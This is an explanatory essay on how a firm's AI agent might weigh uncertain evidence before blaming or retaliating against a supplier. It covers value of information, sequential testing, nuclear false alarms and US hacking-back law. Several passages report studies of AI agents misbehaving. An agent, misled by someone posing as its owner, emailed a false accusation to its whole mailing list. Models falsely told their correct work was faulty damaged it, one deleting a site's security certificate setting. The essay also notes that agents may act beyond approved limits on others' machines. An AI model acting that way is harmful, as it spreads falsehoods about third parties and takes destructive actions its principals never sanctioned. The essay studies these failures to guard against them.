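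Such manipulation already happens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry where AI agents receive ratings and found widespread signs of manipulation on all three blockchains (shared public ledgers) it examined. One reviewer rated the same agent up to 1,181 times.

Ratings based on real payments are harder to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments by AI agents to rate service providers by their links to others that a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method. But all the payments together came to only $6.1 million, so the manipulation would have cost at most about $1.2 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

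### Do language models believe false accusations?

If an agent will act on an accusation alone, someone who wants to use it to harm a third party may not need to fake technical evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an experiment in which a researcher posed as an agent's owner, told it that a named person was trying to harm the agent and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The agent emailed its entire mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It could have sent a correction later, but the recipients would already have read the accusation.

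*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accusations change a model's beliefs in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves. Forty open-weight models, playing as villagers, rated how suspicious the accuser and the accused were on a scale from −3 to +3. A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points on average when it came from a villager and by 0.74 when it came from a wolf. It also lowered suspicion of the accuser, so a wolf could make itself look more innocent by falsely accusing a villager.

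The models relied heavily on whether they already trusted the accuser. When they trusted the accuser, a wolf's message raised suspicion of its target as much as a villager's did. The larger models could resist accusations from players they already distrusted, and on average they became more suspicious of a wolf they already distrusted when it blamed somebody else. Other settings may give different results, because the study did not include the leading commercial models and players in Werewolf expect frequent accusations.

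Models did better when they could compare an accusation with their own experience. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents decided whether to help each other, then gossiped about how others had behaved. Two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the honest agents still did better than the attackers, because they discounted gossip that did not match their own dealings. A firm's agent that has worked with a supplier for years has similar evidence of its own, but may have none about a stranger.

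An AI agent's accusation can carry almost no information even when nobody is lying. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents passed work along a chain and had to say which link had introduced a defect. When the defect was an omission, GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, blamed the first link 95% of the time, almost regardless of which link was at fault. Its answers supplied about 2% of the information needed to identify the right link, compared with about 31% for a Claude model. The agents rarely declined to name a link, though they were allowed to. Before the firm's agent relies on another agent's accusation, it should find out how often that agent blames the same party when someone else is at fault.

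An agent can also wrongly accept that its own work is to blame. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could find evidence that supported the work, but not the facts that would have settled the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%. The stronger models often damaged it after finding the supporting evidence. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a website's security certificate setting after recognising that no replacement existed, which cut off secure access to the site.

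The researchers then told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check independently. The share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. It fell to 12% when a separate program blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, though, so the results do not show whether these agents would also have dismissed a true one.

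## When is it better to wait and find out more?

An agent that doubts its evidence can look for more, but looking takes time and money and may not change its decision. Whether to look depends on the value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect its decision to turn out if it learns something first. In 1966, Ronald Howard, an American engineer who helped to found decision analysis, showed how to calculate this value. He imagined a construction firm bidding for a contract and asked how much it would be worth to the firm to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is the firm's expected profit if it knows that bid, minus its expected profit if it has to guess. The information is worth nothing if the firm would make the same offer with or without it.

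### What a check is worth

In the deleted-records example, the agent is 70% sure that the supplier is guilty. That is not sure enough for a public accusation, which has a value of 2 if correct and −18 if mistaken. Without more evidence, the agent should accuse nobody, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the agent could find out for certain whether the supplier is guilty. There is a 70% chance that it would find the supplier guilty, accuse it and gain 2. Otherwise it would leave the supplier alone and gain nothing. The average gain is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so no investigation can be worth more than 1.4 to the firm.

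Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a forensic check flags a guilty supplier 95% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. The agent can work out its value as follows:

1. The chance that the supplier is guilty and the check flags it is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.
2. The chance that the supplier is innocent and the check flags it is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006.
3. After a flag, the probability of guilt is 0.665/0.671, or 0.99, so the agent accuses the supplier.
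4. Without a flag, the probability of guilt is about 0.11, so it does not.
5. The check is therefore worth 0.665 × 2 − 0.006 × 18, or about 1.22.

Suppose that a forger may have planted what the check looks for, so that it flags an innocent supplier 30% of the time. The figure in step 2 rises to 0.09, and a flag raises the probability of guilt to only 0.665/0.755, or 0.88. That is below the threshold, so the agent would not accuse the supplier whatever the result, and the check is worthless. It still catches 95% of guilty suppliers, and a forensic company would probably advertise that figure. With these numbers, the check becomes worthless once it flags more than about a quarter of innocent suppliers.

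Two checks can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. If the agent runs two independent checks of the weaker kind, the chance that both flag the supplier is 90% if it is guilty and 9% if it is innocent. Two flags raise the probability of guilt to 0.96, and running both checks is worth about 0.78. This holds only if a single forger could not have fooled both checks.

### Keeping the choice open

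The 0.9 threshold compares accusing the supplier now with never accusing it. Usually the agent could also accuse it next week.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the supplier is guilty, which is above the threshold for accusing it. Accusing the supplier now is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 18 = 1.0. But if the cloud provider's records will settle the matter next week, waiting is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, because the agent would still accuse a guilty supplier a week later and would never accuse an innocent one. If the agent makes a public accusation today, it gives up the chance to decide after seeing the records.

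This advantage depends on the accusation being irreversible. If the firm could completely undo a mistaken accusation, the agent could make it today, read the records next week and withdraw it if it was wrong. Accusing today would then also be worth 1.9, so waiting would have no advantage.

Economists discovered this effect independently in two studies of land, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a simple version with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. Let X be the later benefit of developed land and Y the later benefit of preserved land, both unknown today. An owner who waits will learn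 both values and choose the larger, and so expects E[max(X, Y)], where E is the average over all possible outcomes. An owner who plans using today's averages expects only max(E[X], E[Y]).

The expected value of choosing between X and Y after finding out what each is worth can never be smaller than the expected value of choosing now. The difference is the option value of waiting, also called quasi-option value. For the agent that is 95% sure, X is either 2 or −18 and Y is 0, so the expected value is 1.9 if it chooses after finding out and 1.0 if it chooses now, and the option value is 0.9.

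Fisher concedes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had used the averages anyway. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often. His example was a ring road through public forests around Paris. The result holds even for planners who do not mind risk, so the case for waiting does not depend on disliking risk.

According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. An agent that has already studied every surviving record will learn nothing by waiting. Waiting must also leave the choice open. If an intruder is about to publish the firm's salaries, doing nothing is also irreversible, because the agent can't undo the publication.

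The result is less clear-cut when the choice is not all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when an owner can develop part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect can fail for people who strongly prefer their benefits to be spread evenly over time. A public accusation is close to all or nothing, so the simple version of the result fits it fairly well.

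Waiting usually causes some loss. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) says that a firm should commit to an investment only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. Suppose a week's delay costs the firm 0.5 whoever is guilty. By waiting for the records, the agent avoids an expected loss of 18 × (1 − p) from accusing an innocent supplier. That loss is less than 0.5 only if p is above about 0.97, so the chance to learn the truth next week raises the threshold for accusing the supplier today from 0.90 to about 0.97.

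### When to stop looking

An agent that always waits for one more piece of evidence will never act. If it stops as soon as the evidence looks bad enough, it may eventually find a case against anyone. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) offers a way to avoid both problems. The investigator decides in advance what rate of each kind of mistake is tolerable, then gathers evidence until the likelihood ratio crosses an upper or a lower bound.

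Let α be the tolerable chance of finding an innocent suspect guilty, and β the tolerable chance of clearing a guilty one. The upper bound is (1 − β)/α and the lower bound is β/(1 − α). If the firm sets α at 5% and β at 10%, the upper bound is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower bound is 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105.

Suppose the agent discovers that whoever deleted the records also made small deletions on many earlier nights. For a fee, the cloud provider will say whether the supplier's machine was connected on any one of those nights. The machine was connected on 60% of them if the supplier is guilty, and on 20% if the supplier is innocent. Each "yes" therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

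| Night checked | Supplier's machine connected? | Likelihood ratio so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | No | 1.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 4.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 13.5 |
| 5 | No | 6.75 |
| 6 | Yes | 20.25 |

The ratio passes 18 on the sixth night, and the agent stops waiting. The odds that the supplier was guilty started at 7 to 3 and are now about 47 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the machine had been connected only on the third night, the ratio would have fallen to 0.094 by the sixth, and the agent would have stopped waiting and dropped the supplier as a suspect.

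With these figures, the agent would need to check seven or eight nights on average. If it fixed the number in advance, it would need at least eleven nights to keep its error rates as low. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The upper bound also protects an innocent supplier, whose ratio has at most a one in 18 chance of ever reaching 18, however many nights the agent checks. This holds only if the agent also counts the nights that favour the supplier and the nights are independent. A forger who connected through the supplier's machine every night could push the ratio as high as he liked.

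The test gives a guilty result for 5% of innocent suppliers. The share of suppliers with a guilty result who are in fact innocent also depends on the probability of guilt the agent started with. If the agent had started at 0.05 instead of 0.70, a ratio of 18 would have raised the probability only to 0.49. The agent should therefore compare the final probability with its threshold, and keep investigating if it falls short.

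Two American nuclear alerts illustrate how easy it is to neglect the lower bound. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, show 200 incoming missiles. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered the crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution they could easily reverse. A minute later NORAD, which received data from all the warning satellites and radars, reported that none of them had detected an attack.

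That should have been enough to end the alert, but it lasted another half hour. Officers at the Pentagon even raised it to a more serious level, and a flying command post took off over the Pacific. Three days later the same fault caused another alarm. NORAD formally ruled out an attack in less than four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 13 more to stand down. The officers had checklists for responding to signs of an attack, but apparently hadn't agreed on how much contrary evidence was enough to end an alert.

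### When waiting is a mistake

When a harm is continuing, waiting can do more damage than the information is worth. Suppose a guilty supplier will cause a further loss of 10 unless the firm accuses it. At a 0.70 probability of guilt, accusing the supplier now is worth −4 on average and never accusing it is worth −7. If the agent can learn the truth after half of that loss has occurred, waiting is worth 0.7 × (2 − 5) = −2.1, where 2 is the value of correctly accusing a guilty supplier. Waiting is therefore still the best choice. Accusing now is better only if more than about 7.7 of the 10 units would be lost before the agent learned the truth. Suspending the supplier's access would usually prevent that loss and so remove the reason to accuse early.

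Evidence can also be lost during the wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that the provider overwrites the records that the forensic check needs. After a week, the records have only a 48% chance of surviving, so the value of planning to run the check at that point falls from 1.22 to about 0.58. This is a reason to collect evidence quickly, but not to accuse anyone quickly. In the Solar Sunrise case, the man who stopped his computer from deleting old log entries preserved evidence without accusing anybody. The firm's agent can ask the provider on the first day to keep a copy of the records, and the agent can decide later what to do with it.

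The attacker may also use the delay. A guilty supplier that knows about the investigation could alter its own logs, copy more data or move stolen money out of reach. Before asking the supplier for an explanation, the agent should therefore secure records that the supplier cannot change.

A guilty supplier could also stall by repeatedly promising to send its logs the following week. The agent can prevent this by setting a deadline at the start, but a missed deadline does not prove the supplier is guilty. If the agent is still only 70% sure at the deadline, it should close the investigation without publicly accusing the supplier.

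### Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre near Moscow. The alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, as Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, so the popular story that Petrov saved the world by not reporting the launch is probably wrong. He reported that the alarm was false.

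Petrov decided before he could be sure. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a 2001 reprint of an article by Forden, Podvig and Postol, reports from an interview that he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) quotes him as saying that there was no rule about how long he could think, but that every second took time away from the country's leaders.

Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. In the first five minutes, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not the missiles were real, so the operators' report had a likelihood ratio close to 1.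 Ten or fifteen minutes later, the same report would have been strong evidence of a false alarm.

Petrov had better reasons for doubt. The satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. Even so, he told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50" (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). He told the BBC that he relaxed 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

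The case for waiting before retaliating was extremely strong here, because a nuclear launch cannot be undone and much better information was only minutes away. But the incident does not show that Petrov alone prevented a war. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig said in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway.

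Petrov's case is also poor evidence that an officer should trust his instincts over an alarm. He himself estimated that he was as likely to be wrong as right, and one good result is not enough to tell judgement from luck. The case is little help in choosing between suspects, because Petrov doubted whether an attack had happened, and everyone knew who would have been behind a real one.

The Soviet leaders could wait because their predecessors had prepared for it. Podvig describes how the Soviet Union decided around 1970 to rely on missiles that could survive an attack, in hardened silos, instead of launching as soon as a warning came. On an alarm, the leaders could send a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, then hold back the order until they had confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of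 the mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The leaders might have lost most of those launchers by waiting, but they could still have retaliated. Similarly, a firm with good backups can safely spend a month finding out who deleted its records.

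## What can an agent do without knowing who is responsible?

If a firm spends a month finding out who deleted its records, it still has to act in the meantime. Its AI agent can sort the possible responses by how much each one depends on identifying the right party and how easily the firm can undo it.

| Response | Depends on naming the right party? | Can the firm undo it? | Cost of a mistake, and who pays |
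|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | No | Yes | Storage space; the firm |
| Tell a human | No | Yes | A few minutes' attention; the firm |
| Isolate the affected system | No | Yes | Lost work; the firm and its customers |
| Replace credentials | No | Rarely needs to | Brief disruption; the firm and its users |
| Restore a backup | No | Only if it keeps a copy of the damaged system | Recent work and evidence; the firm |
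| Ask the suspect to explain | A little | Mostly | Some ill feeling, or a warning to the culprit; both firms |
| Suspend dealings | Yes | Mostly | Lost business; both firms |
| Accuse the suspect publicly | Yes | Hardly | Reputation and customers; mainly the supplier |
| End the contract or withhold payment | Yes | Partly | Lost income; mainly the supplier |
| Counter-attack | Yes, including whose machine it is | Often not | Damage to whoever owns the machine; prosecution of the firm's staff |

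The order is only rough. For example, a firm can repay withheld money more easily than it can withdraw a public accusation. But the losses from unnecessary repairs fall mostly on the firm, while those from mistaken punishments fall mostly on the supplier. An agent that counts only its principal's losses will therefore be too reluctant to contain harm and too willing to retaliate.

### Repairs that can go wrong

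An agent can make repairs without knowing who the attacker was, but some repairs are worthwhile only if an attack is likely enough. If taking the data pipeline offline for an hour would lose the firm 0.1 units of value and prevent a loss of 2 units from a real attack, the agent should do it whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. In a hospital, where going offline can delay treatment, the threshold may be much higher.

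Restoring a backup can let the intruder back in and destroy evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) advises organisations to plan how to check a backup before restoring it. An intruder who got in a month ago could have left a back door in last week's copy. Restoring also overwrites the intruder's traces, so the agent should first copy the damaged system to a place the intruder can't reach.

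The guidance also recommends settling in advance who makes each decision, how to reach that person at any hour and what to do if nobody answers. An agent may discover an attack when nobody is at work. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several groups of machines over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day. While the agent waits for an answer, it can preserve the logs and isolate the affected machine, but it should take no action against the supplier.

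### Defence on other people's machines

Some measures that security teams call defensive still require knowing who is responsible, because they affect computers that belong to someone else. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that attackers routinely work through company servers, university networks and personal devices they have broken into. Customers of a cloud company may also share one physical machine, so a strike on the attacker's account can disrupt the other customers on that machine.

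Raghavan and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest a rule of thumb for the United States: defenders may generally do what they like inside their own network, but run legal risks beyond it. Small technical details can determine which side of that line a measure falls on:

- **Decoys.** A firm may set up a fake website and record what a fraudster types into it. It may break the law if it installs software on the fraudster's computer to record keystrokes there.
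- **Tripwires.** A firm may mark a file so that it reports who opens it on the firm's network. The legal risk begins if the file keeps reporting after a thief has copied it elsewhere.
- **Scanning.** A firm may probe the devices on its own network, but probing an attacker's network could be illegal.

An AI agent can go from defending its own firm's network to acting on someone else's computer without any change in its instructions. In one of the lawyers' examples, an attacker takes over a server inside a firm, and the firm's agent has permission to probe and counter threats on the network. If the agent follows the attacker's connection to a third party's computer and takes the same measures there, the firm could face criminal charges and a lawsuit. The agent needs a technical limit on which machines it can reach, because it may not recognise where the firm's network ends.

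### The law on hacking back

Hacking back means breaking into or disabling the systems that a victim believes its attacker used. The main American law against it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to send it code in order to damage it. Raghavan and colleagues explain that the ban applies regardless of who does this or why, so a victim that correctly identified its attacker's server would still break the law by taking it down. If the server belonged to somebody innocent, the owner could also sue.

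The Department of Justice warned in 2015 that a victim "should not attempt to access, damage, or impair another system" that seems to be involved in an attack, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance On Cyber Incidents*. The attacker may also retaliate if the victim does so. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic. They stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, and a private firm would not have that protection.

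Some members of Congress have tried to relax the ban. The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a U.S. House bill, would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against prosecution. A victim could have entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the intrusion or watch what the attacker did, but could not have destroyed other people's data there. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and wait for an acknowledgement. Americans whom the victim targeted could still have sued, and the defence would have expired after two years. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB4036*.

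According to the bill's findings, only defenders with "a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use such methods, but the findings give no number. That standard is hard to reconcile with the permission to break in to find out who the attacker is, since a defender who needs to do that is not yet sure. The two are consistent if the defender knows that a computer belongs to the attacker but not who the attacker is. This is probably uncommon, because attackers prefer to use other people's computers.

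One part of the bill would have let a firm act without choosing a target. The firm could have hidden a program in its files that reported its location after a thief copied it, as long as the program destroyed no data, did not disable the thief's computer and opened no back door. The program would have gone wherever the thief took it.

More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships capture foreign vessels. The United States last issued one in 1815, according to Risky Business' *America Wants to Hack the Planet*. Representative David Schweikert introduced such a bill in August 2025, but Congress had not acted on it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

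The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (July 2026) announced another bill. Licence holders could target only foreigners "responsible for" cyberattacks on Americans or their property, and would have to log their activities and post a bond. But Lee says they would split the profits with the government, and the bill would bar lawsuits over what a licence authorises. A licence holder would therefore gain from attacking a designated suspect and lose little if the designation was wrong. The 2017 bill would have let some people harmed by a mistake claim compensation.

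In March 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration did not aim to have companies conduct offensive operations, CyberScoop reported. That policy changed on 12 August, when President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It set up a programme that lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems under government control. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must coordinate on every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury or to amount to a use of force. A company that finds it has targeted an American's computer must stop and report it.

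The memorandum also requires officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes operations easier to approve, but a lack of clear intelligence is weak evidence for the assumption when state hackers try to look like criminals. If the assumption is wrong, an American company could attack a foreign government's hackers without anyone having decided to confront that government.

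Companies that join may still face lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has an exception for authorised law enforcement, but Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says it is unclear how far this covers a private company acting for the government. The exception would not protect a company from prosecution abroad. *License to Hack?* (2026), from Raghavan and colleagues' law firm, Crowell & Moring, adds that AI agents could exceed an operation's approved limits faster than people can supervise them.

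Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at large companies to stay out of the programme while the risks are so poorly defined. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reports that in mid-October the government was still preparing to staff the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect participants. The ban on hacking back still applies to everyone outside the programme, so an ordinary firm's AI agent cannot lawfully do it even if it is sure who attacked it.

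A firm can instead ask a court for permission to disable an attacker's systems. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order against the group behind Trickbot, a network of infected computers, and disabled the internet addresses of the servers that controlled it. Microsoft had to show the court what the servers were doing, but it could bring the case against unnamed defendants without knowing who they were.

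Even a measure that doesn't depend on knowing who is responsible can harm innocent people. In 2014, criminals were using a service run by the company No-IP to control infected computers, and Microsoft used a court order to take over more than twenty of No-IP's internet domains. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals' traffic, but a technical error also cut off legitimate customers, millions of them by No-IP's account. Microsoft returned the domains within days, which ended the disruption but could not undo the outage those customers had already suffered.

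### The plea of necessity

Unlike a countermeasure, a state's plea of necessity does not depend on finding a culprit. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, it succeeds only if the state meets all these conditions:

- The measure is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states it affects or of the international community.
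- The state did not contribute to the emergency.
- The obligation it breaks does not itself rule out the plea.

The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and began to spill oil. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain did not have to show that Liberia was to blame, and the danger was obvious to everyone.

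A state can plead necessity without proving that anyone is guilty, but it needs strong proof of the danger. Hungary's plea failed partly because it lacked that proof. In 1989 it stopped work on dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, arguing that they threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests, but found that the danger was too uncertain and not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to respond, and that it had helped to bring the situation about.

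The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts, applies the plea to cyberattacks whose origin is unclear. If an attack through a foreign server were about to shut down a country's power grid, the country might be allowed to disable the server without knowing who controlled it. It could not do so if blocking the traffic at its own border would stop the attack, or if a foreign hospital depended on the server. The Articles leave open whether the country would have to compensate the server's owner.

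Only states can use the plea, so it does not protect a firm from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its conditions are still a useful check on any measure that might harm a bystander. In the deleted-records example, permanently cutting off the supplier would fail the first condition, because suspending its access would protect the records just as well.

### Measures that expire

Suspending a supplier depends on a judgment about who is responsible, but a mistaken suspension does limited harm if it ends soon. Suppose it does 0.1 units of harm a day to an innocent supplier and the firm combined. A week's suspension then does 0.7 units of harm. If nobody reviews it for 180 days, it does 18 units, as much as a mistaken public accusation, even though the firm could have lifted it at any time.

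The agent can prevent this by making the suspension lapse after a week unless somebody confirms it. The firm then needs a reason to continue the suspension, rather than the supplier having to seek reinstatement. Similarly, if an American federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. The applicant must usually also put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful.

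An agent could keep a supplier suspended indefinitely by renewing the suspension every week on the same evidence. The firm should require new evidence for each renewal, or approval from a person who did not make the original decision. A guilty supplier could also behave well for a week and then cause harm again. When the suspension lapses, the firm can restore only the access the supplier needs, such as permission to read records but not delete them.

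The agent can also make a measure conditional, for example by telling the supplier that it will suspend access on Friday unless the supplier sends its logs. An innocent supplier may miss the deadline because it hasn't seen the message, or because it can't release the logs without breaking a promise to another customer. The agent should therefore threaten only what it could already justify, such as a week's suspension. If it threatens a public accusation when it is only 70% sure, and the supplier misses the deadline, it must either back down or take a step it expects to do more harm than good.

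### If the attacker comes back

Containment alone leaves the attacker free to try again. Aspen Digital argues that the current approach does not deter attackers, who collect ransoms averaging $2 million and operate with near impunity from countries that tolerate them. It also warns that careless offensive action can harm innocent people and escalate conflicts.

The strength of the objection depends on how well the repairs work. Suppose an attacker tries once a month, succeeds half the time and does 10 units of damage with each success, or 60 a year on average. If repairs cut the success rate to 5%, the expected damage from this attacker falls to 6 a year, and even a punishment certain to hit the right target could prevent no more than that. If repairs cut the rate only to 40%, the expected damage is still 48 a year, and the firm has much more reason to find out who is responsible. The attacker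 may also move on to firms with weaker defences, which the first firm's repairs don't protect. This example leaves out whether unpunished attacks encourage other attackers.

Containment also cannot recover data that a thief has already copied. An article in The Cipher Brief rejects retaliation but argues for a right "to interrupt a crime in progress". During a theft, the victim can often see the next computer its data is passing through, but the law allows the victim only to record the traffic. This argument is stronger than the one for revenge because the benefit is immediate and doesn't depend on punishing anyone. However, the next computer may belong to an innocent third party. The victim can usually stop the theft by disconnecting its own machine, so it would need the new right mainly when disconnecting would do serious damage or the data had already left.

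The firm can also pass its evidence to people with more authority or better records, so that its agent does not have to decide who is guilty. A cloud provider can check who pays for an account and close it, and the police can get a warrant. But the provider or the police may do nothing. The sponsors of the 2017 bill complained that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015.

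## Does holding back invite more harm?

A firm that repairs the damage after every attack and punishes nobody may attract more attackers. Suppose an attacker would gain 3 units by deleting the firm's records and lose 10 if the firm retaliated. The attacker can expect to gain if the chance of retaliation is below 30%. If the firm's AI agent retaliates only when it is nearly certain who is guilty, an attacker that hides well can keep that chance close to zero, and so can anyone else who learns how the agent behaves.

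RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same complaint about governments. It argues that states lack a public response short of formal legal attribution, and that cyberattacks continue as a result. This is hard to check against past cases because, as Blagden (2020) points out in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, the best measure of deterrence is the number of attacks that people considered and then abandoned, which nobody can observe. Most of the argument therefore rests on theory.

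### Attackers who hide behind each other

The model of Baliga and colleagues, which distinguishes false alarms, detection failures and misidentification, has one defender and several possible attackers. It has two stages:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity and decides whether to attack. An attack gains it x, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.
2. The defender sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate against anyone. Retaliating against a guilty party gains it y, and retaliating against an innocent one costs it 1 − y.

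The defender retaliates against a suspect when the probability that the suspect is guilty is at least 1 − y. This is the action threshold C / (B + C), with B equal to y and C equal to 1 − y. If y is 0.4, for example, the defender must be at least 60% sure.

An attacker compares x with how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation.

Suppose a firm has two suppliers, Alder and Birch, that might tamper with its records. A clue appears in the logs after 60% of Alder's attacks and 30% of Birch's, and never without an attack. If each supplier attacks 100 times, the clue appears 60 times after Alder's attacks and 30 times after Birch's, so when the clue appears, the probability that Alder is guilty is 60/90, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, the firm retaliates against Alder whenever it sees the clue.

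Now suppose Birch doubles its attacks to 200. Each supplier's attacks then produce the clue 60 times, so the probability that Alder is guilty when the clue appears falls to 0.5, and the firm stops retaliating. Alder's chance of being punished for an attack drops from 60% to zero, even though neither Alder nor the logs have changed, so Alder now has a reason to attack more often.

Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect and attack more too. This process has a limit, because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If Alder also doubled its attacks, the probability that it was guilty would return to 0.67 and the firm would start retaliating again.

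A defender therefore can't safely concentrate on its most aggressive opponent. If the firm assumed that Alder was behind every attack, Birch could attack as often as it liked. Baliga and colleagues make this criticism of the 2018 American cyber strategy, which focused on China and Russia.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In this model, some improvements in a defender's ability to detect and attribute attacks always strengthen deterrence or at least do not weaken it. Two examples are reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker.

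The defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it without knowing who did it. In the example, the firm never retaliates against Birch, because the clue never makes Birch more than 50% likely to be guilty. If Birch's attacks left no clue, Birch would be no safer, but the firm could be certain that any clue came from an attack by Alder.

An improvement in detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi ones. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes the evidence against Israel less convincing too, and Iran stops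 retaliating altogether. Before the improvement, Israel used 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia used 50%. Afterwards, both use all of them.

The second is looking for conclusive proof. Suppose American investigators learn that North Korean hackers sometimes leave a snippet of code that nobody else uses. When an attack comes from a North Korean server without the snippet, the investigators have a reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the numerical example, the snippet appears in only a quarter of attacks, so the defender still needs to threaten retaliation on weaker evidence. But it becomes more reluctant to retaliate on that evidence, and the attacker uses a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

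Both results depend on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect. A secret improvement in detection can only help the defender.

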